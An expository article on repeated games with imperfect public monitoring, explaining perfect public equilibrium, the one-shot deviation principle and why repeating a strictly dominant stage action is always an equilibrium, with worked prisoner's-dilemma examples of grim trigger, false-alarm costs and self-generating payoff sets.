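# Perfect public equilibrium and the one-shot deviation principle: when a dominant action is enough to sustain cooperation

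## Repeated games with public signals

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players face the same decision every period and can base their actions on past events. Economists use repeated games to study cartels, work teams, informal insurance, and governments whose promises have to be credible. In many of these settings, players don't see exactly what the others did. Firms in a cartel see the market price but not each other's output, and members of a team see whether a project succeeded but not who worked on it. If all players see the same evidence of past play, however imperfect, the game has public monitoring. Perfect public equilibrium (PPE) is the usual equilibrium concept for these games.

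Most of the theory concerns cooperation sustained by threats. Players give up a gain today because a bad signal would bring worse treatment tomorrow, which works only if they care enough about the future. But sometimes the cooperative action is each player's best action in any single period, whatever the others do. Cooperation then requires no threats or patience, as long as the game stays the same from one period to the next. To test whether other strategies form an equilibrium, theorists usually use the one-shot deviation principle, which requires checking only deviations that last a single period.

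### The stage game

The stage game is the game the players play in each period. Each player i has a finite set of actions, and all players choose at the same time. An action profile a lists one action for each player, and u_i(a) is player i's expected payoff from it.

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player could get more by changing only their own action. Strict dominance is much stronger. An action is strictly dominant for a player if it gives that player more than any other action would, whatever the others do. If every player has a strictly dominant action, the profile of those actions is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

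The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, presents it as a partnership in which each of two partners either works (cooperates) or shirks (defects). One partner's expected payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating in either column, so it is strictly dominant, and both partners end up with 0 when they could have had 2 each. Dominance depends only on the payoffs, so with different payoffs cooperating could be the dominant action.

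### Signals, histories and strategies

At the end of each period, all players see a public signal y, which appears with probability π(y|a) when they play action profile a. Perfect monitoring is the special case in which the signal is the action profile. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, uses the same payoffs with two signals, good and bad. The good signal has probability 2/3 if both partners cooperate, 1/2 if only one does, and 1/4 if neither does. So even when both cooperate, they see the bad signal a third of the time.

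The public history at the start of period t is the list of signals so far, h^t = (y_0, …, y_{t−1}). It is empty when t = 0, and with two possible signals there are 1,024 public histories after ten periods. Each player also remembers their own past actions, which nobody else saw.

A strategy specifies an action, or a lottery over actions, for everything the player might have seen and done. It is a public strategy if it depends only on the public history. "Always defect" is public, and so is grim trigger, the plan to cooperate until a bad signal appears and then defect forever. "Defect after a bad signal, unless I was the one who defected" is a private strategy, because it uses the player's own past action. Barton (2026) points out in *(Ab)using Indifference* that public strategies leave no room for atonement, because a player who defected must behave exactly as one who cooperated would after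 the same signals.

A public strategy may have to cover infinitely many histories, but it can often be described briefly. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, represent any profile of pure public strategies as a set of states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states as signals arrive, and an action for each player in each state. Grim trigger needs two states. Play starts in the cooperative state and moves permanently to the punishment state after the first bad signal.

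### Adding up payoffs over time

Players weigh the future with a discount factor δ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A payoff next period counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. The payoff of the whole game to player i is the expected value of

(1−δ) Σ δ^t u_i(a_t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor (1−δ) puts the total on the same scale as a single period's payoff, so a payoff of 2 in every period is worth 2. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 today followed by nothing is worth 0.3. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, interprets δ as either a measure of impatience or the probability that the relationship lasts another period.

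From any point in the game, the same payoff splits into today's part and the rest:

v_i = (1−δ) u_i(a) + δ Σ π(y|a) w_i(y), summed over the signals y.

Here w_i(y) is the continuation value after signal y, meaning the payoff player i expects from the next period onward, again on the scale of one period. When the other players use public strategies, player i's action today can affect their later behavior only by changing the probabilities of the signals.

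### Why stage payoffs are averages over signals

The set-up so far has a problem, because people usually notice what they earn. If a partner who cooperated earned exactly 2 or exactly −1, they could infer the other partner's action from those earnings, and the noise in the public signal would no longer hide it.

The usual way out is to treat u_i(a) as an average. What player i actually receives in a period is r_i(a_i, y), which depends only on the player's own action and the public signal, and

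u_i(a) = Σ π(y|a) r_i(a_i, y), summed over the signals y.

Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, calculates such payoffs for a noisy prisoner's dilemma, and the same method applies to the partnership. A partner who cooperates must receive 8 after a good signal and −10 after a bad one. The average payoff is then (2/3)(8) + (1/3)(−10) = 2 if the other partner also cooperates and (1/2)(8) + (1/2)(−10) = −1 if the other defects. A partner who defects must receive 9 after a good signal and −3 after a bad one. A partner who cooperated and received −10 learns only that the signal was bad, which both partners already knew. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 9*, explains that without the assumption, a player's payoff could carry private information about the opponents' play.

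Suitable payoffs do not always exist. If the good signal were equally likely whether or not the other partner cooperated, no pair of numbers could average 2 in one case and −1 in the other. Wolitzky calls the assumption that suitable payoffs exist "observed own payoffs" and notes that a full-rank condition guarantees it. Roughly, this condition means that different actions lead to signal probabilities different enough to tell apart. If it fails, the modeller may have to assume that players do not see their own earnings, and should ask whether that is reasonable.

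Wolitzky warns that when theorists compare signals of different quality, they often hold the table of expected payoffs fixed, which implicitly changes the realised payoffs. For instance, if the chance of a good signal under joint cooperation rises from 2/3 to 3/4, the cooperating partner's realised payoffs must change from 8 and −10 to 5 and −7.

### Perfect public equilibrium

A profile of strategies is a perfect public equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

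1. Every player's strategy is public.
2. After every public history, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from that point on.

"Every" includes off-path histories, those that never occur if everyone follows the strategy.

With perfect monitoring, subgame perfect equilibrium rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. It requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the game that begins when everyone knows exactly what has happened so far. But actions in the noisy partnership are hidden, so a partner who has seen a bad signal after one period still does not know what the other one did, and no new subgame begins, then or later. As Xu observes, the only subgame is the whole game, so subgame perfection requires no more than Nash equilibrium.

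Subgame perfection can fail to exclude empty threats in these games. Suppose an alarm can sound only if at least one of two partners has defected, and each threatens to respond to it with an action that ruins them both. If both cooperate, the alarm never sounds and the threat is never carried out, so a severe enough threat can support a Nash equilibrium among patient players. Subgame perfection does not exclude this equilibrium because a partner who defected cannot tell whether the other did too, so no subgame starts at the alarm. PPE excludes it because both partners hear the alarm, which makes it part of the public history, and ruinous play from that point is not a Nash equilibrium.

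The first condition, that all players use public strategies, lets us speak of a Nash equilibrium from a given public history onward even when the players have different private histories. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, note that beliefs about other players' private histories are irrelevant under this condition, because the others' future play depends only on signals that everyone has seen.

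How much the second condition adds depends on the signals. Suppose every signal has positive probability whatever the players do, as in the partnership example. Then every public history can occur. If a player could gain by deviating after one of them, planning that deviation would raise the player's expected payoff from the start, so the profile would not be a Nash equilibrium. Mailath and Morris conclude that under this full-support assumption every Nash equilibrium in public strategies is a PPE. At the other extreme, with perfect monitoring, PPE coincides with subgame perfect equilibrium, as Levin points out.

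### Why a private memory gives no advantage

A PPE consists of public strategies, but a player can deviate to a strategy that also depends on their own past actions. If everyone else uses a public strategy, the player can do just as well with a public strategy.

A public history h can be compatible with two pasts, one in which player i cooperated last period and one in which i defected. The other players look only at h, so they will behave identically after either past. Any plan i adopts from here on therefore leads to the same probabilities of future actions and signals, and so to the same expected payoff, in both cases. This means a plan that is best after one past is also best after the other. If i picks one such plan for each public history and follows it whatever i did before, the result is a public strategy, and no private strategy earns more.

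In symbols, let σ_−i(h) be what the others do at h, and let V_i(h) be the most that player i can get from h onward. Then

V_i(h) = max over a_i of { (1−δ) u_i(a_i, σ_−i(h)) + δ Σ π(y|a_i, σ_−i(h)) V_i(h, y) },

where (h, y) is the history h followed by the signal y. Player i's own past actions appear nowhere in the equation. Karabegovic credits the result to a lemma in the 2006 textbook by Mailath and Samuelson. It means that anyone checking for a PPE can ignore private deviations altogether: if no public deviation pays, no private one does either.

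The argument relies on the other players ignoring their private information and on the stage game staying the same in every period. If a player's past hidden actions affected current payoffs, that player would have good reason to take them into account.

It also shows only that a private strategy cannot do better, so it does not rule out equilibria in which several players use private strategies at once. Wolitzky shows that every pure-strategy sequential equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises and everyone plays sensibly given their beliefs about what has happened) has the same outcomes as some PPE. This is because a player who does not randomise can work out their own past actions from their strategy and the public signals, so an instruction such as "if you cooperated and the signal was good, cooperate" can be shortened to "if the signal was good, cooperate". A player who randomises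 cannot always work out their past actions this way, and in some games private strategies then reach outcomes that no PPE can.

### Where the concept came from

The model grew out of research on cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that see the market price but not their rivals' output or the random shocks to demand. Each firm's output is a function of past prices, which is now called a public strategy. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then produce at the competitive level of the one-period game for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand. These price wars still happen because without them each firm would want to overproduce.

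Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) studied the same oligopoly, concentrating on equilibria in which all firms act alike after every history. Their second paper, *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), moved the analysis from strategies to payoffs. Its central idea, self-generation, starts by separating today's payoff from the continuation values. In an equilibrium the continuation values must themselves be equilibrium payoffs, so one can look for a set of payoffs in which each is supported by continuation values from the same set, without writing out an infinite strategy.

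*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), whom later writers usually credit with PPE, gives conditions under which public signals can support any feasible payoffs that leave each player with at least what that player could secure alone. The main condition is that there are action profiles from which deviations by two different players never produce the same signal probabilities, so the signals help to show who deviated. The theorem also requires players to discount the future very little.

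## The one-shot deviation principle and the dominance result

Nobody can check the definition of a PPE case by case, because there are infinitely many public histories and, after each one, infinitely many strategies a player could switch to. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, notes that even a five-round prisoner's dilemma gives each player more than two billion strategies. The one-shot deviation principle reduces the task to comparing single actions.

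### Checking one action at a time

A one-shot deviation departs from a strategy at one history and follows it again from the next period. Let σ be the profile under test, and let W_i(h) be player i's payoff from history h onward if everyone follows σ. If i takes action a_i at h and then returns to σ, the one-shot gain is

g_i(h, a_i) = (1−δ) u_i(a_i, σ_−i(h)) + δ Σ π(y|a_i, σ_−i(h)) W_i(h, y) − W_i(h), summed over the signals y.

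The first two terms are today's payoff from the deviation and the expected value of what follows. The last term is the value to i of staying with σ.

The principle applies when players discount the future and stage payoffs are bounded, as they always are with finitely many actions. A profile of public strategies is then a PPE if and only if g_i(h, a_i) ≤ 0 for every player i, public history h and action a_i.

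The "only if" direction is immediate, because a one-shot deviation is itself a deviation. The "if" direction needs a proof, because a player might plan a long series of deviations in which a later gain more than makes up for an early loss, and it isn't obvious that checking one-shot deviations is enough to rule out such a plan.

### Why the test is enough

Suppose player i abandons σ at history h_0 and follows some other strategy, while the others keep to σ. Signals arrive, play passes through histories h_1, h_2, … and i takes actions a_0, a_1, a_2, …. Take the one-shot gain from each of these actions and add up the first T of them with discounting:

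g_i(h_0, a_0) + δ g_i(h_1, a_1) + … + δ^(T−1) g_i(h_(T−1), a_(T−1)).

Each gain includes the value of returning to σ next period, and the next gain subtracts it. In expectation, these intermediate values cancel, so the gains sum to i's payoff from the first T periods, plus δ^T W_i(h_T), minus W_i(h_0).

Now let D_t be i's payoff from period t onward if i carries on with the deviation. Then

D_0 − W_i(h_0) = E[ Σ δ^t g_i(h_t, a_t) ] + δ^T E[ D_T − W_i(h_T) ], where the sum runs from t = 0 to T−1.

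The left side is the total gain from the deviation. The last term is a remainder, the part of the gain that comes after the first T periods. It is no larger than δ^T times the gap between i's highest and lowest stage payoffs, so it vanishes as T grows. In the partnership game that gap is 4, and with δ = 0.95 the remainder after 200 periods is below 0.0002. In the limit,

total gain = E[ Σ δ^t g_i(h_t, a_t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

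If no one-shot gain is positive, the sum cannot be positive, which proves the principle. The proof also covers private deviations, since it does not restrict how i chooses the actions.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, call this identity the performance difference lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it by the same cancellation. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it for discounted rewards.

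In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray credits the one-shot deviation principle to David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for dynamic programming, the theory of how one person should make a sequence of decisions. The principle carries over to games because each player faces a one-person problem when the other players' strategies are fixed.

Ray and Ali both prove the principle by contradiction. They suppose that no one-shot deviation is profitable but some other deviation is, and they cut that deviation off at a date late enough that it remains profitable. Since no one-shot deviation is profitable, the player is no worse off after undoing the last departure, then the one before it, and so on until only the first is left. That single departure would still be profitable, which contradicts the assumption.

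Ray's version assumes two general conditions. Consistency means that if two courses of events share a beginning, the one that is better overall is also at least as good from the point where they diverge. Continuity means that events far enough in the future hardly affect the payoff. Discounted sums of bounded payoffs satisfy both conditions, but long-run averages violate continuity and some changing preferences violate consistency. In those cases, the one-shot test can give a wrong answer.

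The argument does not require subgames, which the noisy partnership lacks. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) can therefore define a strict form of PPE through one-shot deviations at each public history and still rule out every longer deviation. Wolitzky uses the principle to complete the theory of self-generation. If a bounded set of payoffs is self-generating, one can build strategies for each payoff in it that leave no profitable one-shot deviation, and by the principle those strategies are a PPE.

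### Every history and every action

The check has to include histories that never occur when everyone follows the strategy, because a player who deviates ends up at these off-path histories, and the one-shot gains there count toward the total gain from deviating.

Ali sets an exercise in which this shortcut fails. Ann and Bob see each other's actions and both play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's previous action. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The discount factor δ is 0.3. If Ann defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting, and her payoffs of 4, −1, 4, −1, and so on are worth 2.846. This is less than the 3 she gets from steady cooperation, so no one-shot deviation on the path is profitable. But if she defects forever, she gets 4 once and 1 in every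 later period, which is worth 3.1.

The identity shows that Ann's gain comes from the second period. After her first defection, tit-for-tat prescribes that she cooperate while Bob defects, and following it from there is worth 0.154 to her. Defecting instead is worth 1, because both then defect forever. Her one-shot gains are therefore −0.154 in the first period, 0.846 in the second and zero afterwards, when tit-for-tat also prescribes defection. The discounted total is −0.154 + 0.3 × 0.846, or 0.1 after rounding, which is the difference between 3.1 and 3.

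With these payoffs, tit-for-tat passes the on-path check whenever δ is at least 1/4, but it is a Nash equilibrium only when δ is at least 1/3. It is not subgame perfect at any δ.

Like the on-path check, observing actual play can miss a flaw at an off-path history. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models decisions by consensus, where a proposal passes unless somebody vetoes it. In one version, the rule is for two parties to let each other's demanding proposals pass in normal times but veto them during a punishment phase, which only some vetoes trigger. With the parameter values used in the paper, this rule is subgame perfect only if the probability of another round is between 2/9 and 0.343. Above that range, a party in the punishment phase does better by letting the proposal pass, since that may restore the relationship. In the paper's simulations, pairs of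 learners trained for two million rounds often agreed even when one of them could have gained by departing from its rule.

The test must also cover every action, including those that lower today's payoff. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma that Levin studies, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who cooperates against a defector gets −1. Both players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. After a bad signal, the only deviation is to cooperate. This lowers the player's payoff today from 0 to −1, but it makes a good signal, and therefore a return to cooperation, more likely.

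Suppose the good signal has probability 0.95 if both players cooperate, 0.4 if one does and 0.1 if neither does, and let δ = 0.95. If a player deviates by cooperating after a bad signal, while the other defects, this lowers the current payoff by 0.05 after multiplying by (1−δ). It also raises the chance of a good signal by 0.3. The continuation value is about 0.26 higher after a good signal than after a bad one, so the player gains 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.26, or about 0.074. The deviation is profitable, so the profile is not an equilibrium. By Levin's conditions, the profile is an equilibrium only when δ is between about 0.71 and 0.87. Less patient players would defect after a good signal, and more patient ones would cooperate after a bad one.

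### Small gains can accumulate

Suppose someone checks a strategy by computer and finds that no one-shot deviation gains more than a small amount ε. By the identity, a longer deviation gains at most

ε (1 + δ + δ² + …) = ε/(1−δ).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.95 that is 0.2, twenty times the one-shot gain.

A permanent deviation can gain much more than a one-shot deviation. Suppose a player could earn 0.2 more in every period by switching to another action, with no reaction from anyone else. With δ = 0.95, switching for one period gains (1−δ) × 0.2 = 0.01, while switching permanently gains 0.2. The one-shot gain looks negligible only because it is averaged over the whole future. To guarantee that no deviation gains more than 0.01, one-shot gains would have to stay below 0.0005.

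It also matters when one measures the gain from deviating. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria, Second Version* (2003) requires a player's actions after every history to be within ε of a best response, measured at the time of deviation. Radner's earlier concept measures the gain from the start of the game, which is more lenient because discounting shrinks late gains. With δ = 0.95, a gain of 1 after 100 periods is worth only about 0.006 at the start.

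### Why a dominant action is enough

Now suppose that every player i has a strictly dominant action in the stage game, written a_i*. The dominance margin is the least that i can lose in one period by playing anything else:

m_i = min [ u_i(a_i*, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i) ], over all a_i other than a_i* and all actions a_−i of the others.

With finitely many actions, this number is always positive. In the original partnership, defection is dominant with a margin of 1. If defecting paid 2 less in each case, cooperation would be dominant, again with a margin of 1:

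| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 1 | −2 |

The dominance result is that if each player plays a_i* after every public history, the profile is a PPE for every δ ∈ [0, 1).

**Proof by the one-shot test.** Write a* for the profile in which everyone plays their dominant action. Under the strategies, everyone plays a* from the next period onward whatever signal appears, so every continuation value is u_i(a*). A player who deviates to a_i for one period may change the probabilities of the signals, but no signal leads to anything different. The one-shot gain is therefore

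g_i(h, a_i) = −(1−δ) [ u_i(a*) − u_i(a_i, a*_−i) ] ≤ −(1−δ) m_i < 0.

This holds at every history and for every other action, so by the one-shot deviation principle the profile is a PPE. In the example, a partner who defects once loses 0.05 if δ = 0.95 and 1 if δ = 0. A more patient partner loses less on this scale, but defecting always causes a loss.

The result can be proved directly, without the one-shot deviation principle. After any public history, the other players take the actions a*_−i in every period, whatever signals they see. In each period, player i therefore gets u_i(a*) by playing the dominant action and at least m_i less by playing anything else. No strategy earns i more than u_i(a*) in any period, so none has a higher discounted total than always playing the dominant action.

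The direct proof needs few assumptions, so it also works for games with a known last period and for players who care about long-run averages, a case where the one-shot test can fail. The players don't need to share a discount factor, and the signal can reveal everything or nothing.

Both proofs depend on continuation payoffs that are the same whatever the signal. Levin points out that when continuation payoffs do not depend on today's outcome, some player will want to deviate unless today's actions are a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Partners in the original prisoner's dilemma therefore can't cooperate in a PPE unless their continuation payoffs depend on the signals.

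### What the result assumes

The strategies have to prescribe the same actions after every history. Suppose one partner in the modified game planned to cooperate only after bad signals. The other could then defect, losing 1 today to make a bad signal, and so the partner's cooperation tomorrow, more likely. Cooperation would still be dominant within the period, but the continuation values would vary with the signal.

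The dominance result also assumes that the stage game stays the same from period to period, though it still holds if the game changes in ways the players cannot influence and the same action remains dominant throughout. It can fail when past actions alter later payoffs, for example when each penalty reduces the deposit from which later penalties are taken. A deposit can also act like a continuation payoff, as in *Refundable Deposits* (2026), where players recover their deposit only if no one deviates.

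Finally, the payoffs u_i must include everything the players care about, so no player can receive an outside reward for deviating. If a competitor secretly paid a partner 1.5 for every defection, that partner would gain 0.5 per period by defecting, and cooperation would no longer be dominant for them.

### What dominance adds to Nash equilibrium

The result does not require strict dominance, because playing a Nash equilibrium of the stage game after every history is always an equilibrium of the repeated game. Dall'Ara explains in *Handout* that this holds because the others' future actions do not depend on what a player does now. Ali uses the same fact to show that a repeated game always has an equilibrium.

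In a Nash equilibrium, a player can be indifferent between the prescribed action and another one, so a tiny change in payoffs can upset the equilibrium. McLean and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that every deviation that affects play or payoffs lower the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount η. Repeating a stage-game equilibrium with that property meets their requirement at every public history. They measure η in units of one period's payoff, so it corresponds to the margin m_i here, and to (1−δ) m_i in the one-shot gains above.

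A strict Nash equilibrium also has a margin, but only against the actions the others are expected to take. Suppose defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 1, as in the modified partnership, but joint defection gives 0 instead of −2. Joint cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, and a partner who defects from it loses 1. But against a defector, cooperating gives −1 and defecting gives 0, so a partner who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to defect today does better to defect.

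In the modified partnership itself, that chance is irrelevant, because cooperating gives a payoff 1 higher than defecting whether the other partner cooperates, defects by mistake or decides by tossing a coin. So a partner who is sure that today's action won't affect later play doesn't need to predict what the other will do this period.

### A dominant action is not a dominant strategy

A dominant strategy of the repeated game must be best against every strategy the other players might use, including strategies that react to past actions. Playing the stage game's dominant action in every period usually does not meet this condition.

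Defection is dominant in the original partnership, but always defecting is not dominant when the partnership is repeated and the partners see each other's actions. Against tit-for-tat, a partner who always defects gets 3 in the first period and 0 afterwards, worth 3(1−δ), while a partner who always cooperates gets 2 in every period. Always cooperating therefore does better whenever δ exceeds 1/3. With δ = 0.9, for example, it earns 2 and always defecting earns 0.3. Rasmusen makes the same point about the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where always defecting is an equilibrium strategy but not a dominant one.

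The stage-game comparison holds the other player's action fixed, but that action can change over several periods. Defecting always gains a player 1 today, but against tit-for-tat the player loses 3 tomorrow because the other partner stops cooperating. In his study of how cooperation emerges among egoists without a central authority, Axelrod worked out when no strategy can do better than the population average if everyone else plays tit-for-tat. With the partnership's payoffs, this requires a δ of at least 1/3.

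Very impatient players are an exception. A partner who cooperates gives up 1 today and, at most, gets 3 instead of 0 in every later period. If δ is below 1/4, even that gain is smaller than the loss, so always defecting is a best response to anything the other partner might do.

Always cooperating has the same limitation in the modified partnership, where cooperation is dominant. An opponent might cooperate at first and then always do the opposite of what the partner did last period. Against this opponent, always cooperating yields 2 once and then −1 forever, which is worth −0.7 with δ = 0.9, while always defecting yields 1 in every period. The opponent loses by defecting against a cooperator, but a dominant strategy must be best even against opponents who play badly. A PPE requires only that each strategy be best against the strategies the others are using. Always cooperating meets this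 requirement when the others always cooperate, though the same game can have other equilibria in which they don't.

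## A noisy prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant

Defection is dominant in the original partnership, so the dominance result makes permanent defection, rather than cooperation, an equilibrium at every δ. How much better the partners can do by reacting to the signals depends on how informative the signals are.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, use a version from Mailath and Samuelson's textbook that shows both how cooperation becomes possible and what it costs:

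| | Payoffs | Probability of the good signal |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 0.9 |
| One defects | 3 for the defector, −1 for the other | 0.8 |
| Both defect | 0 each | 0.1 |

One example is two firms that restrict output to keep the market price high. The chance of a low price is 0.1 if neither firm cheats, only 0.2 if one does, and 0.9 if both do.

A partner who always defects gets 3 or 0 in each period, so no equilibrium can give either partner less than 0, the minmax payoff. Permanent defection by both partners gives each 0, so it is the harshest punishment available in any equilibrium.

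### When grim trigger works

Suppose both partners play grim trigger, and let v be the value of the cooperative state. Each gets 2 today. With probability 0.9 the signal is good and they continue, and otherwise they get 0 from then on:

v = 2(1−δ) + 0.9δv, so v = 2(1−δ)/(1−0.9δ).

A partner who defects once gains 1 today, worth 1−δ. The chance of a good signal falls by 0.1, which costs 0.1δv. Defecting does not pay if

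0.1δv ≥ 1−δ.

Substituting for v gives 1.1δ ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.909. After a bad signal, both partners defect regardless of later signals, so by the dominance result neither gains by deviating. Grim trigger is then a PPE by the one-shot deviation principle. Wolitzky gives the general condition for these payoffs as δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1, where p and q are the probabilities of a good signal when nobody defects and when one partner does. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this is again 1.1δ ≥ 1.

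At the threshold, v is exactly 1. One might expect it to rise with patience, but it falls:

| δ | Value of grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 10/11 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 |

The reason is that false alarms end cooperation. Even if nobody defects, a bad signal arrives with probability 0.1 in each period, so cooperation lasts ten periods on average. Ten periods matter a good deal to a partner with δ = 0.9, but a partner with δ = 0.999 cares about roughly the next thousand, so ten make very little difference.

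### Punishing less

Patient partners can use a milder punishment. Suppose that after a bad signal, they use a public lottery to decide whether to switch to permanent defection or carry on as if the signal had been good. Wolitzky calls this tolerant grim trigger. The smallest probability of switching that still deters defection is 10(1−δ)/δ, which is 1 at the threshold, 0.53 when δ = 0.95 and 0.10 when δ = 0.99.

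The value of this strategy is 1 at every δ from 10/11 upward. To deter defection, a bad signal must lower a partner's continuation value by some amount d with 0.1δd = 1−δ, since defecting adds 0.1 to the chance of a bad signal. But bad signals also arrive with probability 0.1 when both cooperate, so false alarms cost each partner 0.1δd, which is again 1−δ. Hence

v = 2(1−δ) + δv − (1−δ), which gives v = 1.

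More patience lets the partners punish less often, but each punishment then destroys more value, and the two effects cancel.

A punishment of fixed length does nearly as well without a lottery. With δ = 0.95, the partners can defect for 15 periods after a bad signal and then return to cooperating. This is a PPE worth 0.99 to each, while 14 periods would be too short to deter defection. The price wars in Green and Porter's cartel work the same way.

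### Working with payoffs instead of strategies

None of this excludes some cleverer strategy that earns more than 1. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's recursive method can settle the matter.

Take any set W of payoff pairs and treat it as a list of permitted continuation values. An action profile a is enforceable on W if one can assign a pair w(y) from W to each signal y so that no player gains by changing their own action today:

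(1−δ) u_i(a) + δ Σ π(y|a) w_i(y) ≥ (1−δ) u_i(a_i′, a_−i) + δ Σ π(y|a_i′, a_−i) w_i(y), for every player i and every other action a_i′.

The left side is then a payoff that W generates. B(W) is the set of all payoffs generated this way. W is self-generating if every payoff in W is also in B(W), so that each can be supported by promises from W.

At δ = 10/11, the two pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) form a self-generating set. Joint defection, followed by (0, 0) after either signal, generates (0, 0). Joint cooperation, followed by (1, 1) after a good signal and (0, 0) after a bad one, generates

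2/11 + (10/11)(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 1 for each partner.

This is grim trigger again, described without any histories.

Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is a PPE payoff. The set has to be bounded because otherwise one could support any payoff v by promising v/δ tomorrow, v/δ² the day after, and so on, without ever delivering it. Conversely, the set of all PPE payoffs is self-generating, because play after any signal in a PPE is again a PPE. It is therefore the largest bounded self-generating set.

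This also lets us compute it by starting with all feasible payoffs and applying B repeatedly, discarding in each round the payoffs that the remaining ones cannot support. If the partners always act alike, we only need to track the highest remaining payoff, which starts at 2. By the false-alarm calculation above, a highest continuation value of x can support at most (1−δ) + δx today, so after n rounds the highest payoff is 1 + δ^n, which approaches 1.

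With δ = 0.9, joint cooperation requires continuation values at least 1.11 apart, but after 21 rounds of the process the highest remaining payoff is only 1.109. From then on, joint cooperation is no longer enforceable, and the set shrinks to 0.

When the partners may act differently, the sets are polygons that gain corners each round. Karabegovic ran the method on these payoffs with her noisier signal. At δ = 0.9, an exact calculation took about 64 hours to reach round 17. When she let the program simplify the polygons' edges, it finished 44 rounds in about ten minutes. At δ = 0.8 and below, only permanent defection remained.

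### The bound of 1

The same reasoning gives a bound for all pure-strategy PPE, including those in which the partners act differently. Let S be the highest total payoff, v_1 + v_2, in any of them, and consider what the partners do in the first period.

If both cooperate, they earn 4 between them today. To deter each from defecting, each partner's continuation value must be at least 10(1−δ)/δ lower after a bad signal than after a good one, so the total must be at least 20(1−δ)/δ lower. The total after a good signal is at most S, and the bad signal has probability 0.1. Therefore

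S ≤ 4(1−δ) + δ[S − 0.1 × 20(1−δ)/δ] = 2(1−δ) + δS,

which means S ≤ 2. If only one cooperates, the partners earn 2 today and S ≤ 2(1−δ) + δS, which again gives S ≤ 2. If both defect, they earn nothing today and S ≤ δS, so S can't be positive.

The total is therefore at most 2 at every δ, so partners with equal payoffs get at most 1 each. Tolerant grim trigger reaches this bound. Cavounidis and colleagues find the same bound for very patient players, and note that partners who randomise can get slightly more, about 1.04 each.

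The bound also implies that no pure-strategy PPE ever has both partners cooperating in the same period if δ is below 10/11. A partner's continuation value after a bad signal can't be below 0, so joint cooperation requires each partner's continuation value after a good signal to be at least 10(1−δ)/δ. These two values can total at most 2, so δ must be at least 10/11.

The partners can still take turns cooperating, one in even periods and the other in odd periods, until the first bad signal, after which both defect forever. The partner whose turn it is has a strong reason to cooperate, since defecting would raise the chance of a bad signal from 0.2 to 0.9. The strategy has the other partner defect, which is dominant anyway. These strategies form a PPE for any δ above about 0.47. At δ = 0.5, the arrangement is worth 0.12 to the partner who cooperates first and 1.55 to the other.

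### Why false alarms waste value

Taking turns is easier to enforce because a bad signal casts suspicion on only one partner. When both are supposed to cooperate, a bad signal is equally strong evidence against each. The partners could try to punish one of them by transferring value to the other, for example through periods in which the first cooperates and the second defects, but the second would then benefit from bad signals and have even more reason to defect. Both continuation values therefore have to fall after a bad signal, and neither partner receives what the other loses.

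The size of the loss depends on how informative the bad signal is. For these payoffs, Wolitzky shows that the best payoff when the partners always act alike is

2 − (1−p)/(p−q),

provided δ is high enough for grim trigger. The numerator is the false-alarm probability under joint cooperation, and the denominator is how much one defection adds to it. Both are 0.1 here, so half of the possible 2 is lost. If p were 0.99 and q were 0.89, a defection would still add 0.1, but false alarms would be ten times rarer and the best payoff would be 1.9.

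### Signals that point to the defector

The waste disappears if the signals distinguish the two partners' defections. Suppose each partner has a separate, independent public signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if that partner cooperates and 0.8 if that partner defects. After a bad signal about partner 1, the partners can lower 1's continuation value by 10(1−δ)/δ and raise 2's by the same amount. Partner 1 then has no reason to defect, because the higher chance of this loss cancels today's gain. Partner 2 can't influence the signal about partner 1, so the transfer doesn't affect 2's incentives. The transfers cancel on average, and no value is lost.

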